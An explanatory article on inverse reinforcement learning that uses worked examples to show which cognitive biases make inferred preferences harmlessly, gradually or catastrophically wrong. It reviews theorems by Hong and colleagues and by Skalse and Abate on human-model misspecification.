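# Which Cognitive Biases Mislead Preference Inference and Which Are Harmless

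## How preferences are inferred from choices, and how the error is measured

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. A social network does this when it picks posts based on a user's past clicks. Economists use the cars people bought under one tax to estimate which cars they would buy under another. Some AI researchers hope to use preference inference to give machines goals that are too complicated to write down.

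In machine learning, inferring preferences from a sequence of decisions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical description of how much each outcome or step is worth, and trains a program to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists had been using a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested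 routes by 16 to 24%.

Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how wants lead to choices, and people do not reliably do what is best by their own lights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention short-sightedness, optimism and the uneven weighing of gains and losses as a few of the many biases that behavioural economists have documented. If an observer ignores a bias, its effects on behaviour are usually misread as part of the person's reward. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the inferred preferences are the opposite of the person's real ones.

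### A decision problem in miniature

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an imaginary agent looking for something to eat in a small grid of streets with donut shops and a vegetarian café. A simplified version of this town is enough to define the terms.

Nora is at a street corner. She can enter a donut shop now, or walk on to a café and eat there one step later. The corner and the café are *states*, the situations she can be in. Entering the shop and walking on are *actions*. Her *reward function* assigns 4 to a donut, 6 to a café meal and 0 to the walk. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by her *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, which here is 0.9. Entering the shop is therefore worth 4, and walking on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

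A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always walk on" is a policy, and so is "enter the donut shop two evenings in three". "Always walk on" is the best policy by Nora's own numbers.

### Running a human model backwards

An observer sees something of Nora's policy and nothing of her reward function. To get from one to the other the observer needs a human model, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. Three are in common use, according to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One has the person always take a best action. Another, maximal causal entropy, has the person trade reward against a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. The third is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur at random:

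P(action a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over every available action b

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward of acting well afterwards. The number β sets how strongly the person responds to differences in value. At β = 0 Nora picks at random. At β = 1 she walks on with probability exp(5.4) ÷ (exp(5.4) + exp(4)), which is 0.80, and at β = 3 the probability is 0.985.

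Economists and machine-learning researchers interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust explain that, to economists, Nora always makes her best choice, and the variation comes from influences she feels but the observer cannot see, such as rain or the smell of a fresh batch. Machine-learning researchers have more often treated the variation as error, or as a taste for varied behaviour. The choice probabilities can be the same under either interpretation, so an observer cannot tell from the data whether an unusual donut choice was a mistake.

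The observer infers preferences by asking which reward function would have made the observed choices likely. Suppose the observer knows the streets, the discount factor and that β = 1, and considers two candidates. Under reward A, the café is worth 6 and a donut 4. Under reward B, the café is worth 4 and a donut 6, so walking on to the café is worth only 3.6 after discounting, and the formula gives the café a probability of 0.083. The observer starts with even odds on A and B, then sees the person choose the donut on the first two evenings and the café on the third.

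- Reward A gives that sequence a probability of 0.198 × 0.198 × 0.802 = 0.031.
- Reward B gives it 0.917 × 0.917 × 0.083 = 0.070.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is now 0.031 ÷ (0.031 + 0.070), or 0.31. The observer thinks Nora probably prefers donuts.

The observer could instead assume that Nora, with the donut shop in front of her, gives anything she must wait for only half its usual weight. Under reward A, the pull of walking on is then 2.7 instead of 5.4, she gives in to the donut with probability 0.786, and the three evenings have a probability of 0.132. Under reward B, they have a probability of 0.014. The same calculation as before now gives reward A a probability of 0.90, so the observer draws the opposite conclusion about what Nora likes from the same three evenings.

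Evans and colleagues obtained this kind of reversal in their full model, which inferred the strength of the bias and the amount of noise along with the preferences. Their agent chose the donut chain in two of three episodes, but the model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

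*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the general case. The person has a true reward function R\* and behaves according to g(R\*), where g describes how people really choose. The observer assumes a human model f and infers a reward function R that satisfies f(R) = g(R\*). The human model is misspecified whenever f and g differ. How serious the resulting error is depends on how far R is from R\*.

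### Noise, bias and unusual tastes

Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who regrets each cigarette. The smoking could be repeated slips, the result of a bias, or simply what this person likes.

Under the Boltzmann formula, the worse of two options never has a probability above one half, whatever the value of β. If abstaining were the better option for the smoker, the probability of smoking thirty days in a row would be below one in a billion. An observer who allows only for random noise must therefore conclude that the smoker values smoking more than abstaining, and becomes more certain with each further day of smoking.

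A systematic bias is a departure from the best choice in a predictable direction. The smoker may feel the pull of the next cigarette far more strongly than the harm to come, and feel it in the same way every morning. More data average out random noise, but they don't remove a systematic bias. An unusual preference would produce the same thirty days of purchases. Some people know the risks, enjoy smoking more than they mind them, and regret nothing. An observer who sees only the purchases cannot distinguish this contented smoker from the one who wants to quit.

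Anyone who wants to help the regretful smoker needs to distinguish preferences from biases. Revealed preference, the economic doctrine that choices define preferences, rejects this distinction when read strictly. On that reading, both smokers prefer smoking and the regret is only talk. No choice is ever biased, so no inference can mistake a bias for a preference. But the doctrine has trouble explaining why some people pay to have temptation put out of their reach.

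### Predicting a person and knowing what the person wants

A program that predicts that both smokers will have a cigarette tomorrow will be right, but its accuracy is no evidence that it has found what either of them values. Even when people choose without bias, a program can predict their choices accurately and still be far wrong about their preferences.

Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that predicts choices perfectly but is wrong. It sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. At β = 1, Nora walks past the donut shop with probability 0.802, so walking on gets −0.22 and entering the shop gets −1.62. She always eats once she reaches the café, so eating there gets 0, the logarithm of 1. With these rewards, the Boltzmann formula reproduces Nora's choice probabilities exactly, but the reward function assigns all the attraction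 to the walk and none to the meal. If the café closed down, Nora would want the donut, but a system acting on this reward function would still send her past the shop to the closed café.

Whether that matters depends on how the inferred preferences will be used. Skalse and Abate observe that if IRL is used only for imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions. Imitation works well when data are plentiful and the new situations resemble the old ones, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). Hong and colleagues point out that the reason to infer a reward is that the environment where it will be used is often unknown. Rawat and Rust cite a simulated four-legged robot whose imitation-trained controller failed completely once researchers disabled two of its legs. With a reward function designed to carry over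 to new conditions, the robot learned to crawl.

Ignoring a bias does little harm if the system only imitates the person. A program that imitates the smoker buys a packet a day, just as the smoker does. A system that optimises an inferred reward ranking smoking above not smoking will go further, because the bias no longer acts only through one person's daily choices. It might set up a standing order, find a cheaper brand and drop the reminder about the clinic.

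### Three measures of error

The obvious way to measure the error in an inferred reward function is the Euclidean distance between its parameters and the true ones, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A second measure compares how the two reward functions rank the available policies. A third is regret, the value lost when a system acts on the inferred reward. It is the difference between the best possible score under the true reward and the score the system gets.

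The three can disagree badly. Give Nora one more option, going home hungry, which is worth 0.

| True reward (donut, café) | Inferred reward (donut, café) | Distance | Ranking of the three options | Value lost, as a share of the gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 8, 12 | 7.2 | unchanged | 0% |
| 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 1.4 | donut and café swapped | 26% |
| 5.3, 6 | 5.5, 6 | 0.2 | donut and café swapped | 2% |
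| 0.04, 0.06 | −0.04, −0.06 | 0.14 | fully reversed | 100% |

The top row shows the case where Nora's β is 2 and the observer takes it to be 1. Her choices are more consistent than the observer expects, so the observer concludes that she cares twice as much about everything as she does. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in a closely related model, a wrong guess about the person's randomness multiplies the whole reward function by the ratio of the true figure to the assumed one. This distance is the largest in the table, but the error has no consequences. The bottom row follows an example in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). A reward function with small numbers is close to its own negative, even though the two rank options in opposite orders.

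Hong and colleagues still used squared parameter distance because the value lost depends on the environment the system acts in, and the dynamics of some environments turn a small difference between two reward functions into a large loss. They argue that nobody can bound performance without knowing the environment, though they concede that more robust measures exist. Skalse and colleagues propose a measure that takes the environment of use into account. It removes the parts of a reward function that don't affect how policies rank in that environment, rescales the rest to a standard size, and then takes a distance. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way, and it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a version of this measure correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with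 0.778 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

Two reward functions can agree on the best policy and disagree about the rest, which is harmless until the best policy becomes unavailable. For example, an observer who correctly ranks the café first but ranks hunger above donuts will advise Nora badly when the café is closed. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one option is than another. The second and third rows of the table contain the same swap, but the loss is 1.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. A bias should therefore be judged by how much value is lost in the setting where the inferred preferences are used. That loss is guaranteed to be zero if the ranking of all policies is unchanged, while parameter distance means little until the scale is fixed.

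### Harmless, graded and catastrophic errors

An error is *harmless* if it leaves the ranking of options unchanged wherever the inferred reward will be used. The doubled reward in the table is the standard example.

A *graded* error is small when the bias is small and grows with it. Suppose Nora's real discount factor is 0.85 and the observer assumes 0.9. Walking on to a café meal worth 6 is then worth 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 to her. The observer, who knows that a donut is worth 4, infers the 5.1 from her choices and estimates the meal's value as 5.1 ÷ 0.9 = 5.67 instead of 6. If her real discount factor is 0.8, the estimate is 5.33, so doubling the discrepancy doubles the error. A mistake of this size only confuses options of similar value. The observer would never send Nora home without a meal, but with the 5.33 estimate would wrongly send her to a noodle bar worth 5.5 instead of the café next door,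 a loss of 0.5.

A *catastrophic* error reverses important rankings or has no upper limit, even for a weak bias or with unlimited data. The regretful smoker is an example of reversal. An error without limit can occur if Nora would love the café but has never noticed it, so she goes in only by accident, if at all. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the inferred gap in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often she chooses each. One café visit in a thousand evenings gives a gap of 6.9 in favour of donuts, one in a million gives 13.8, and with no visits no finite gap is large enough. Hong and colleagues proved that graded and catastrophic errors can both arise, under different assumptions about the person.

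Three questions go a long way towards placing a given bias in one of these grades.

A bias can change how options rank or only how strongly one seems to be preferred. If the donut shop and the café were both one step away, Nora's halving of delayed rewards would shrink the gap in value between them from 1.8 to 0.9 and leave the café ahead. An observer would underestimate how much she prefers the café but would still take her there.

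Some biases consistently favour particular options. At the original corner, the same habit always favours the donut shop because it is always the nearer of the two. A tendency to choose whatever comes first on a list or is already ticked on a form has the same effect. The observer mistakes the effect of an option's position for a preference, and watching for longer only makes the observer more confident in the mistake.

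The effect of an error in an inferred reward can depend on whether the reward is used where it was learnt. The observer who took Nora's discount factor to be 0.9 was wrong about both the factor and the value of a café meal. At the corner these errors cancel, because 0.9 × 5.67 gives the correct 5.1, so every prediction about that corner is right. If the café moves next door to the donut shop, there is no delay to discount, so the errors no longer cancel and the observer undervalues the meal by 0.33.

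## When a wrong model of the person does little harm

An observer who takes Nora's discount factor to be 0.9 when it is 0.85 underestimates how much she values her café meal by 0.33. In this case, a small mistake about how she chooses leads to a small mistake about what she likes. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model always lead to small errors in the inferred preferences.

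Hong and colleagues find that the inferred reward improves as the human model improves, at least under conditions they consider reasonable. Skalse and Abate, however, prove that an error of any size in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about how much the observer knows about the reward function before seeing any behaviour.

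### A person designed to mislead

Hong and colleagues measure how wrong a human model is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of ln(p ÷ q) over the person's real choices, where p is the real probability of the chosen action and q is its probability under the model. With a discount factor of 0.85, Nora walks on to the café with probability 0.750. An observer who knew her rewards but assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would predict 0.802. The divergence is 0.750 × ln(0.750 ÷ 0.802) + 0.250 × ln(0.250 ÷ 0.198), or 0.008. A perfect model has a divergence of 0, and there is no upper limit because a person may keep doing something that is almost impossible under the model.

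Their first theorem shows that an observer with a nearly correct model of a person can still be badly wrong about what that person wants. It holds for any human model and any finite set of recorded actions, in a setting where actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. There is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The error therefore has no limit if the candidate rewards have none. The theorem doesn't rely on odd data in the obvious sense, since each recorded action was the one this person was most likely to take.

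Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of any number a between 0 and 1. The reward for choosing a is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), so a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The observer sees one choice, at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person has a bias that multiplies the probability of choosing from a tiny interval next to 1 by a billion. If the interval takes up a trillionth of the range, the person chooses from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01.

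Such a person is easy to invent once the recording exists, but very unlikely to turn up beforehand. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because the quirk boosts exactly the recorded actions and has no effect in settings that differ even slightly. The construction would also fail with more data, since after a thousand choices by the same person, nearly all of them ordinary, the observer would estimate θ to be close to 0. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable person and every small data set, but it is weak evidence about the biases people have.

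### A bound that grows with the error

The second theorem is the good news. On average over possible data sets,

squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

The divergence here is an average over the situations the person encounters, under their actual reward. The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of the observed choices, plotted against the candidate values of the reward, has one peak and curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

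With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward with the highest average log-likelihood. The true reward's average log-likelihood can be lower by at most the divergence, because no candidate fits the behaviour better than the person's real probabilities do. If the curvature is at least c, the average log-likelihood drops by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the peak. The squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence. This version requires only the observer's own model to be log-concave, which the observer can check.

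For Nora the bound is quite tight. Suppose the value of a café meal is the only unknown. Between the inferred 5.67 and the true 6, the curvature is at least 0.129, so the squared error can be at most 2 × 0.008 ÷ 0.129 = 0.124. The actual squared error is 0.11. If the observer considers any value from 0 to 10, the bound is much looser. Someone who valued the meal at 10 would walk past the donut shop 99 times in 100, and it is hard to infer the strength of a preference from behaviour that barely varies. The curvature at that end is only 0.0054, which allows a squared error of 3.0, or an error of 1.7.

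The bound on the squared error grows linearly with the divergence, so the error itself can grow with the square root of the divergence. Reducing the human model's divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple cases, though it seems a safe assumption about real people. Hong and colleagues explain it with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. They found a violation on a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. When an observer sees the person go up, the likelihood of θ has two peaks. If the peaks are nearly the same height, a slight change in the human model can move the inferred θ from one to the other, and the error jumps.

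### What the bound guarantees for two common biases

Hong and colleagues worked out the divergence for two kinds of bias. If the person's discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, then

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the discount factors ÷ ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

Suppose there are 4 actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.9. The bound is then 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 720.

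This bound is far too large to guarantee anything. An observer who knew nothing and assumed that the person picks among the four actions at random would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or 1.39. An observer who assumed a factor of 0.99 would have to know the true factor to within 0.00002 to bring the bound down to that level.

The other bias is a false belief about what actions lead to. Hong and colleagues model the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events, by raising every probability to some power and rescaling so they sum to 1. If a step goes where the walker intends with probability 0.7 and in each of three other directions with probability 0.1, squaring and rescaling turns the 0.7 into 0.94. The bound is now 2 × number of actions × largest reward × Δ ÷ (1 − discount factor)², where Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the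 believed and true probabilities, for the action with the largest sum. With Δ at about 0.485, as in this example, 4 actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 388.

In both formulas, the bound shrinks to zero with the bias, as it should. But dividing by 1 minus the discount factor allows for a difference that builds up over a very long future, and in most environments it builds up far less. The divergence can be 0.01 when the bound is 720, so the size of the error in practice has to be measured by experiment.

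### Simulated walkers, simulated pilots and ten people

Hong and colleagues first tried these two biases in three small gridworlds, each 8 squares by 4. A simulated person walks towards a goal worth 3. Along the way are lava squares, where the person gets stuck and collects nothing, and a waypoint, where the person can stop and collect 1. Moves go astray 30% of the time. The observer knows all of this except the goal's value, which it tries to infer from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

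A walker with an illusion of control underestimates the danger of the lava and heads for the goal even when the waypoint is much closer and safer. A short-sighted walker settles for the waypoint. In both cases the error in the inferred value grew with the bias, and it grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same false belief about slipping caused more error in one gridworld than in the other two, but it also changed behaviour more there. How much a bias changed the person's behaviour predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

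The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines would push the craft, and others had stopped training too early. The results followed the same pattern.

Finally, 10 people played the game with simplified controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers then gave the observer a series of human models, each a blend of a near-perfect pilot and the imitation of the real players. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the blend came closer to the real players, and a small error in the model never produced a very large error in the reward.

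These results are encouraging, but they cover a narrow case. The observer always had only one unknown number in the reward to infer. The blends in the last experiment were also designed to move directly toward the players' policy, and the final blend was that policy. A researcher who improves a human model one bias at a time has no guarantee that each correction will bring the model closer to the truth, since correcting one bias may expose another that it had been cancelling out.

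### Mistakes that change nothing

For models like the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate (2023) identified exactly which mistakes leave the inferred ranking of all policies correct. A mistake is harmless in this sense if, whatever the person's true reward function, they behave just as the model would predict for some reward function that ranks every policy in the same order. Otherwise the ranking comes out wrong for at least one true reward function.

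They also proved that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the order of all policies:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward;
- potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to every state and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step, where γ is the discount factor.

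Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose that arriving at the café gives Nora a thrill worth 9, and that eating there brings a let-down of 10 because the anticipation is over. If her discount factor is 0.9, the let-down counts as 9 when she decides at the corner, so it cancels the thrill and she chooses as she always did. This is potential shaping with Φ = 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. On a longer journey, each state's Φ adds to the reward on arrival and subtracts the same discounted amount on departure. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and her choices can't change that.

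Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes don't affect a Boltzmann person's choices, so the only completely harmless mistake in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β, as in the earlier example of the doubled reward.

The condition is much looser if the observer only needs to find the best policy. According to Skalse and Abate, an observer using the Boltzmann model can then find it for any person who takes every action at least occasionally and whose most frequent action in every situation is the best one. Suppose the donut shop and the café are next door, and Nora goes to the café 40% of the time, goes hungry 35% of the time and eats a donut 25% of the time. The observer correctly concludes that the café is best, but ranks going hungry above eating a donut. If a bias makes her choose donuts most often, the observer wrongly concludes that donuts are best.

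Skalse and Abate found no misspecification that an observer can tolerate if the observer assumes people always take a best action. Allowing for random mistakes therefore makes an observer more robust, even to mistakes that aren't random.

### How a tiny error in the discount factor can do great damage

The 2023 analysis treated all changes in the ranking alike, however small. Skalse and Abate thought at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. They later checked this with STARC, the distance measure that ignores anything that doesn't affect how policies rank. Their version ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings.

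If all of Nora's options are next door and she chooses afresh every evening, subtracting the average reward removes the irrelevant part. Her 4 for a donut, 6 for the café and 0 for going hungry become 0.67, 2.67 and −3.33, and rescaling to length 1 gives 0.15, 0.62 and −0.77. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their rescaled values. The distances from her true reward to some others are as follows.

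| Inferred reward (donut, café, going hungry) | STARC distance from 4, 6, 0 |
|---|---|
| 8, 12, 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| −4, −6, 0 | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 is what the observer would get by concluding that Nora doesn't care what happens to her.

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer's discount factor differs from the person's by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every human model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which includes all the common ones. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an observer who picks one will almost certainly be at least slightly wrong. Non-exponential discounting adds a further ambiguity.

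The proof depends on the fact that potential shaping only cancels out under the discount factor it was made for. Call the observer's factor γ₁ and the person's γ₂. Shaping made for γ₁ can be split into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The part in brackets is ordinary potential shaping under γ₂, so it makes no difference to someone who discounts by γ₂. The remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), is a genuine reward for reaching s′. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward function even when the discount factors differ only slightly.

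The same thing can happen at Nora's street corner. Her real discount factor is 0.85 and the café meal is worth 6 to her, so she values walking on at 5.1. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows that a donut is worth 4 to her, but this time does not assume that the walk is worth 0. Any values for the walk and the meal that satisfy walk + 0.9 × meal = 5.1 explain her behaviour perfectly.

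| Inferred value of the walk | Inferred value of the meal | Walking on, at 0.9 | Walking on, at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 90 | −94.3 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| −90 | 105.7 | 5.1 | −0.2 |

The observer cannot tell from the behaviour which row is correct. A system that used the bottom row with Nora's real discount factor would send her to the donut shop, because a donut is worth 4 and walking on appears to have negative value.

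Judging the rewards by the observer's discount factor does not solve the problem either. If a person's whole reward function is potential shaping under their own discount factor, they are indifferent between all their options. A second person with exactly the opposite rewards is also indifferent, so the two behave identically and the observer must infer the same reward function for both. Under the observer's discount factor, however, their true reward functions have a STARC distance of 1. The distances from the inferred reward function to the two true ones therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

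A wrong belief about where actions lead does the same kind of damage. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose surface may be firm or slippery. On firm ground, a step to the right goes right. On slippery ground, it goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Aiming right on slippery ground earns an average of 1 under both, so a walker would behave the same way with either. On firm ground, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. The theorem covers any discrepancy between the believed and actual results of actions, even a difference of one in a million in the outcome of a single action.

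### How much the observer already knows

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) restate their criticism of the more optimistic work. They object to measuring error by parameter distance and to assuming that a single reward function fits best, which is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and say that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

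The criticism is fair but incomplete, and Hong and colleagues had already listed most of these points as limitations. They set uniqueness aside as a separate problem, but it is central when the discount factor is wrong, because the harm then comes from the many reward functions that fit equally well.

But an observer rarely must consider every possible reward function. In the gridworld experiments, the observer knew everything but the value of the goal, which ruled out potential shaping. With one unknown number and a fixed scale, distance between parameters is also a sensible measure. If the observer of Nora is sure that the walk is worth 0, only the top row of the table remains possible, and the error is 0.33.

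Partial knowledge of the rewards can also be enough. Suppose the observer knows only that the walk is worth between −2 and 2. At Nora's real discount factor, the observer then values walking on at between 4.7 and 4.9. The true figure is 5.1 and a donut is worth 4, so the observer always ranks the café above the donut. To get the order wrong, the observer would have to believe that the walk is worth less than −14.7 to Nora and the meal 22 or more. If her real discount factor were 0.89, the observer would have to believe that the walk is worth less than −115. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can reverse the order, but a smaller error requires more extreme rewards. In this example, reasonable limits on the size of each reward make the harm from the error a matter of degree rather than catastrophic.

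Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition considers the worst case, so a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest restricting the analysis to reward functions that are likely to be true. In 2023 they gave an extreme example of a person who receives reward from only one kind of step. The discount factor has no effect on which policy is best for that person, so getting it wrong does not harm the inferred best policy.

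Narrowing down the possible rewards protects the observer against errors in the human model, but the restriction has to be correct. Suppose the observer has the right discount factor of 0.9 and is sure that the walk is worth 0, but Nora enjoys it and values it at 1. Walking on is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to her, and the observer infers that the meal is worth 7.1 instead of 6. This error of 1.1 is more than three times the one caused by the wrong discount factor.

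A general preference for simple explanations can't replace that knowledge. Many algorithms break ties by choosing the reward function with the smallest numbers. Given the correct discount factor, this rule would value the walk at 3.0 and the meal at 2.7, although the walk is really worth 0. These values predict Nora's behaviour at the corner perfectly, but if the café moved next door to the donut shop, the system would send her for a donut. Skalse and Abate find that this ambiguity causes no trouble for the standard models as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learnt. In a new environment, the ambiguity is not guaranteed to be harmless, even with a perfect human model.

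The two groups also disagree about small stakes. Skalse and Abate prove that no human model that varies smoothly with the reward is safe against small changes in behaviour, because a small change can make someone who is almost indifferent appear to prefer the opposite. If Nora values a café meal at 0.06 and a donut at 0.04, and both are next door, she chooses the café 50.5% of the time when she has only those two options. A shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Under STARC this is a complete reversal, but getting the donut instead loses Nora only 0.02 in her own units. Skalse and Abate concede that the case of tiny rewards is not very worrying in itself, but potential shaping can make the rewards any size while leaving the person just as close to indifferent.

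How much a near-tie between two options matters depends on why it arose. If Nora is almost indifferent, confusing the two does her almost no harm. But her behaviour would look the same if she cared a great deal and chose very erratically, and then the mistake could do her a lot of harm.

### When a mistake is cheap for the person

A bias that reduces a person's utility very little can still mislead an observer more than you might expect from the small loss, even in a simple case. Suppose someone chooses how many hours a day to run the heating. Their utility is −(x − θ)², where x is the number of hours they choose and θ is their ideal. If θ is 8 and they run it for 8.1 hours, they lose 0.1² = 0.01 in utility. An observer who assumes that they chose well puts their ideal at 8.1, which is off by 0.1.

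In general, a mistake that lowers utility by k shifts the inferred ideal by the square root of k, so a loss of 0.0001 still shifts it by 0.01. Utility is nearly flat around its peak, so a person can stray some way from the ideal without noticing much difference, but the observer treats the choice itself as the ideal. These mistakes are also likely to persist because people have little reason to correct such small losses.

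Hong and colleagues' bound gives the same answer. If the person's choices scatter around 8.1 as in the Boltzmann model, the divergence from a model centred on 8 is 0.01 × β and the curvature is 2 × β. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.01, which is exactly the actual squared error. The bound works here because it depends on how far behaviour departs from the model, not on how much worse off that leaves the person.

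As long as nothing else changes, the observer's mistake does as little harm as the person's. A system that runs the heating for 8.1 hours also leaves them 0.01 worse off. The mistake can do much more harm when conditions change. Suppose a charge of 0.2 an hour is added for heating, in the same units as utility. The best choice is now 7.9 hours, but the person doesn't bother to adjust and stays at 8, which again loses them 0.01. An observer who sees no reaction to the charge infers that the person doesn't care about money. If the charge then rises to 10 an hour, the best choice falls to 3 hours. A system that relies on the inferred preferences would keep the heating on for 8 hours, leaving the person 25 worse off than the best choice would.

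## Random mistakes compared with systematic ones

The person who runs the heating for 8.1 hours instead of 8 makes the same mistake every day. If the hours varied evenly around 8, an observer could average them and correctly infer that the ideal is 8. Random mistakes are the mildest departure from ideal choice, and the Boltzmann model allows for them, but the observer still has to decide how random the person's choices are.

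If the donut shop and the café are next door to each other, Nora's choice between them depends only on β times the difference in their value. A wrong β therefore scales every inferred difference by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking, as in the earlier example of the doubled reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in value, so someone who used to choose correctly 90% of the time now does so 75% of the time.

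This makes a wrong β harmless in simple choices, as long as the same β applies to all of them and the observer has plenty of data and can let the scale of the reward vary.

### Noise that differs between choices and between people

Suppose a café meal is worth 6 to Nora, a donut 4 and a bowl of noodles 3. On Saturdays she chooses at leisure between the café and the donut shop, with β = 2, and picks the café 98% of the time. On weekdays she chooses in a hurry between the café and the noodle bar, with β = 0.5, and picks the café 82% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both choices infers that a donut is worth 4 less than the café meal and noodles only 1.5 less. When the café closes, the observer recommends noodles, although Nora would prefer a donut.

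Nora has no systematic bias here. The observer mistakes her carelessness on weekdays for a weaker preference. The size of the error depends on how much β differs between weekdays and Saturdays, and the inferred order of donuts and noodles flips only if β is more than 1.5 times as high on Saturdays. Watching her choose directly between donuts and noodles would also correct the error, since random noise never makes the worse of two options the more frequent choice.

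Pooling choices from people who differ in how randomly they choose causes a subtler problem. Suppose two people agree that A is worth 1 more than B, and that B is worth 1 more than C. One chooses with β = 3 and the other picks at random. Their pooled choices favor A over B 73% of the time and A over C 75% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 0.98 and 1.09, which puts B only 0.11 above C. But the pooled choices also favor B over C 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.98. No single set of values fits all three percentages. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a general proof by Shirali and colleagues that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of Boltzmann models.

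One remedy is to estimate β separately for different people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this by making β depend on facts about the person and inferring it together with the reward. Since only the product of β and the reward gap affects choices, they have to fix part of the formula for β in advance. Their model also allows β to be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. That is a systematic bias, and observing choices alone is not enough to distinguish it from the opposite preference with a positive β.

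### Learning how noisy each kind of feedback is

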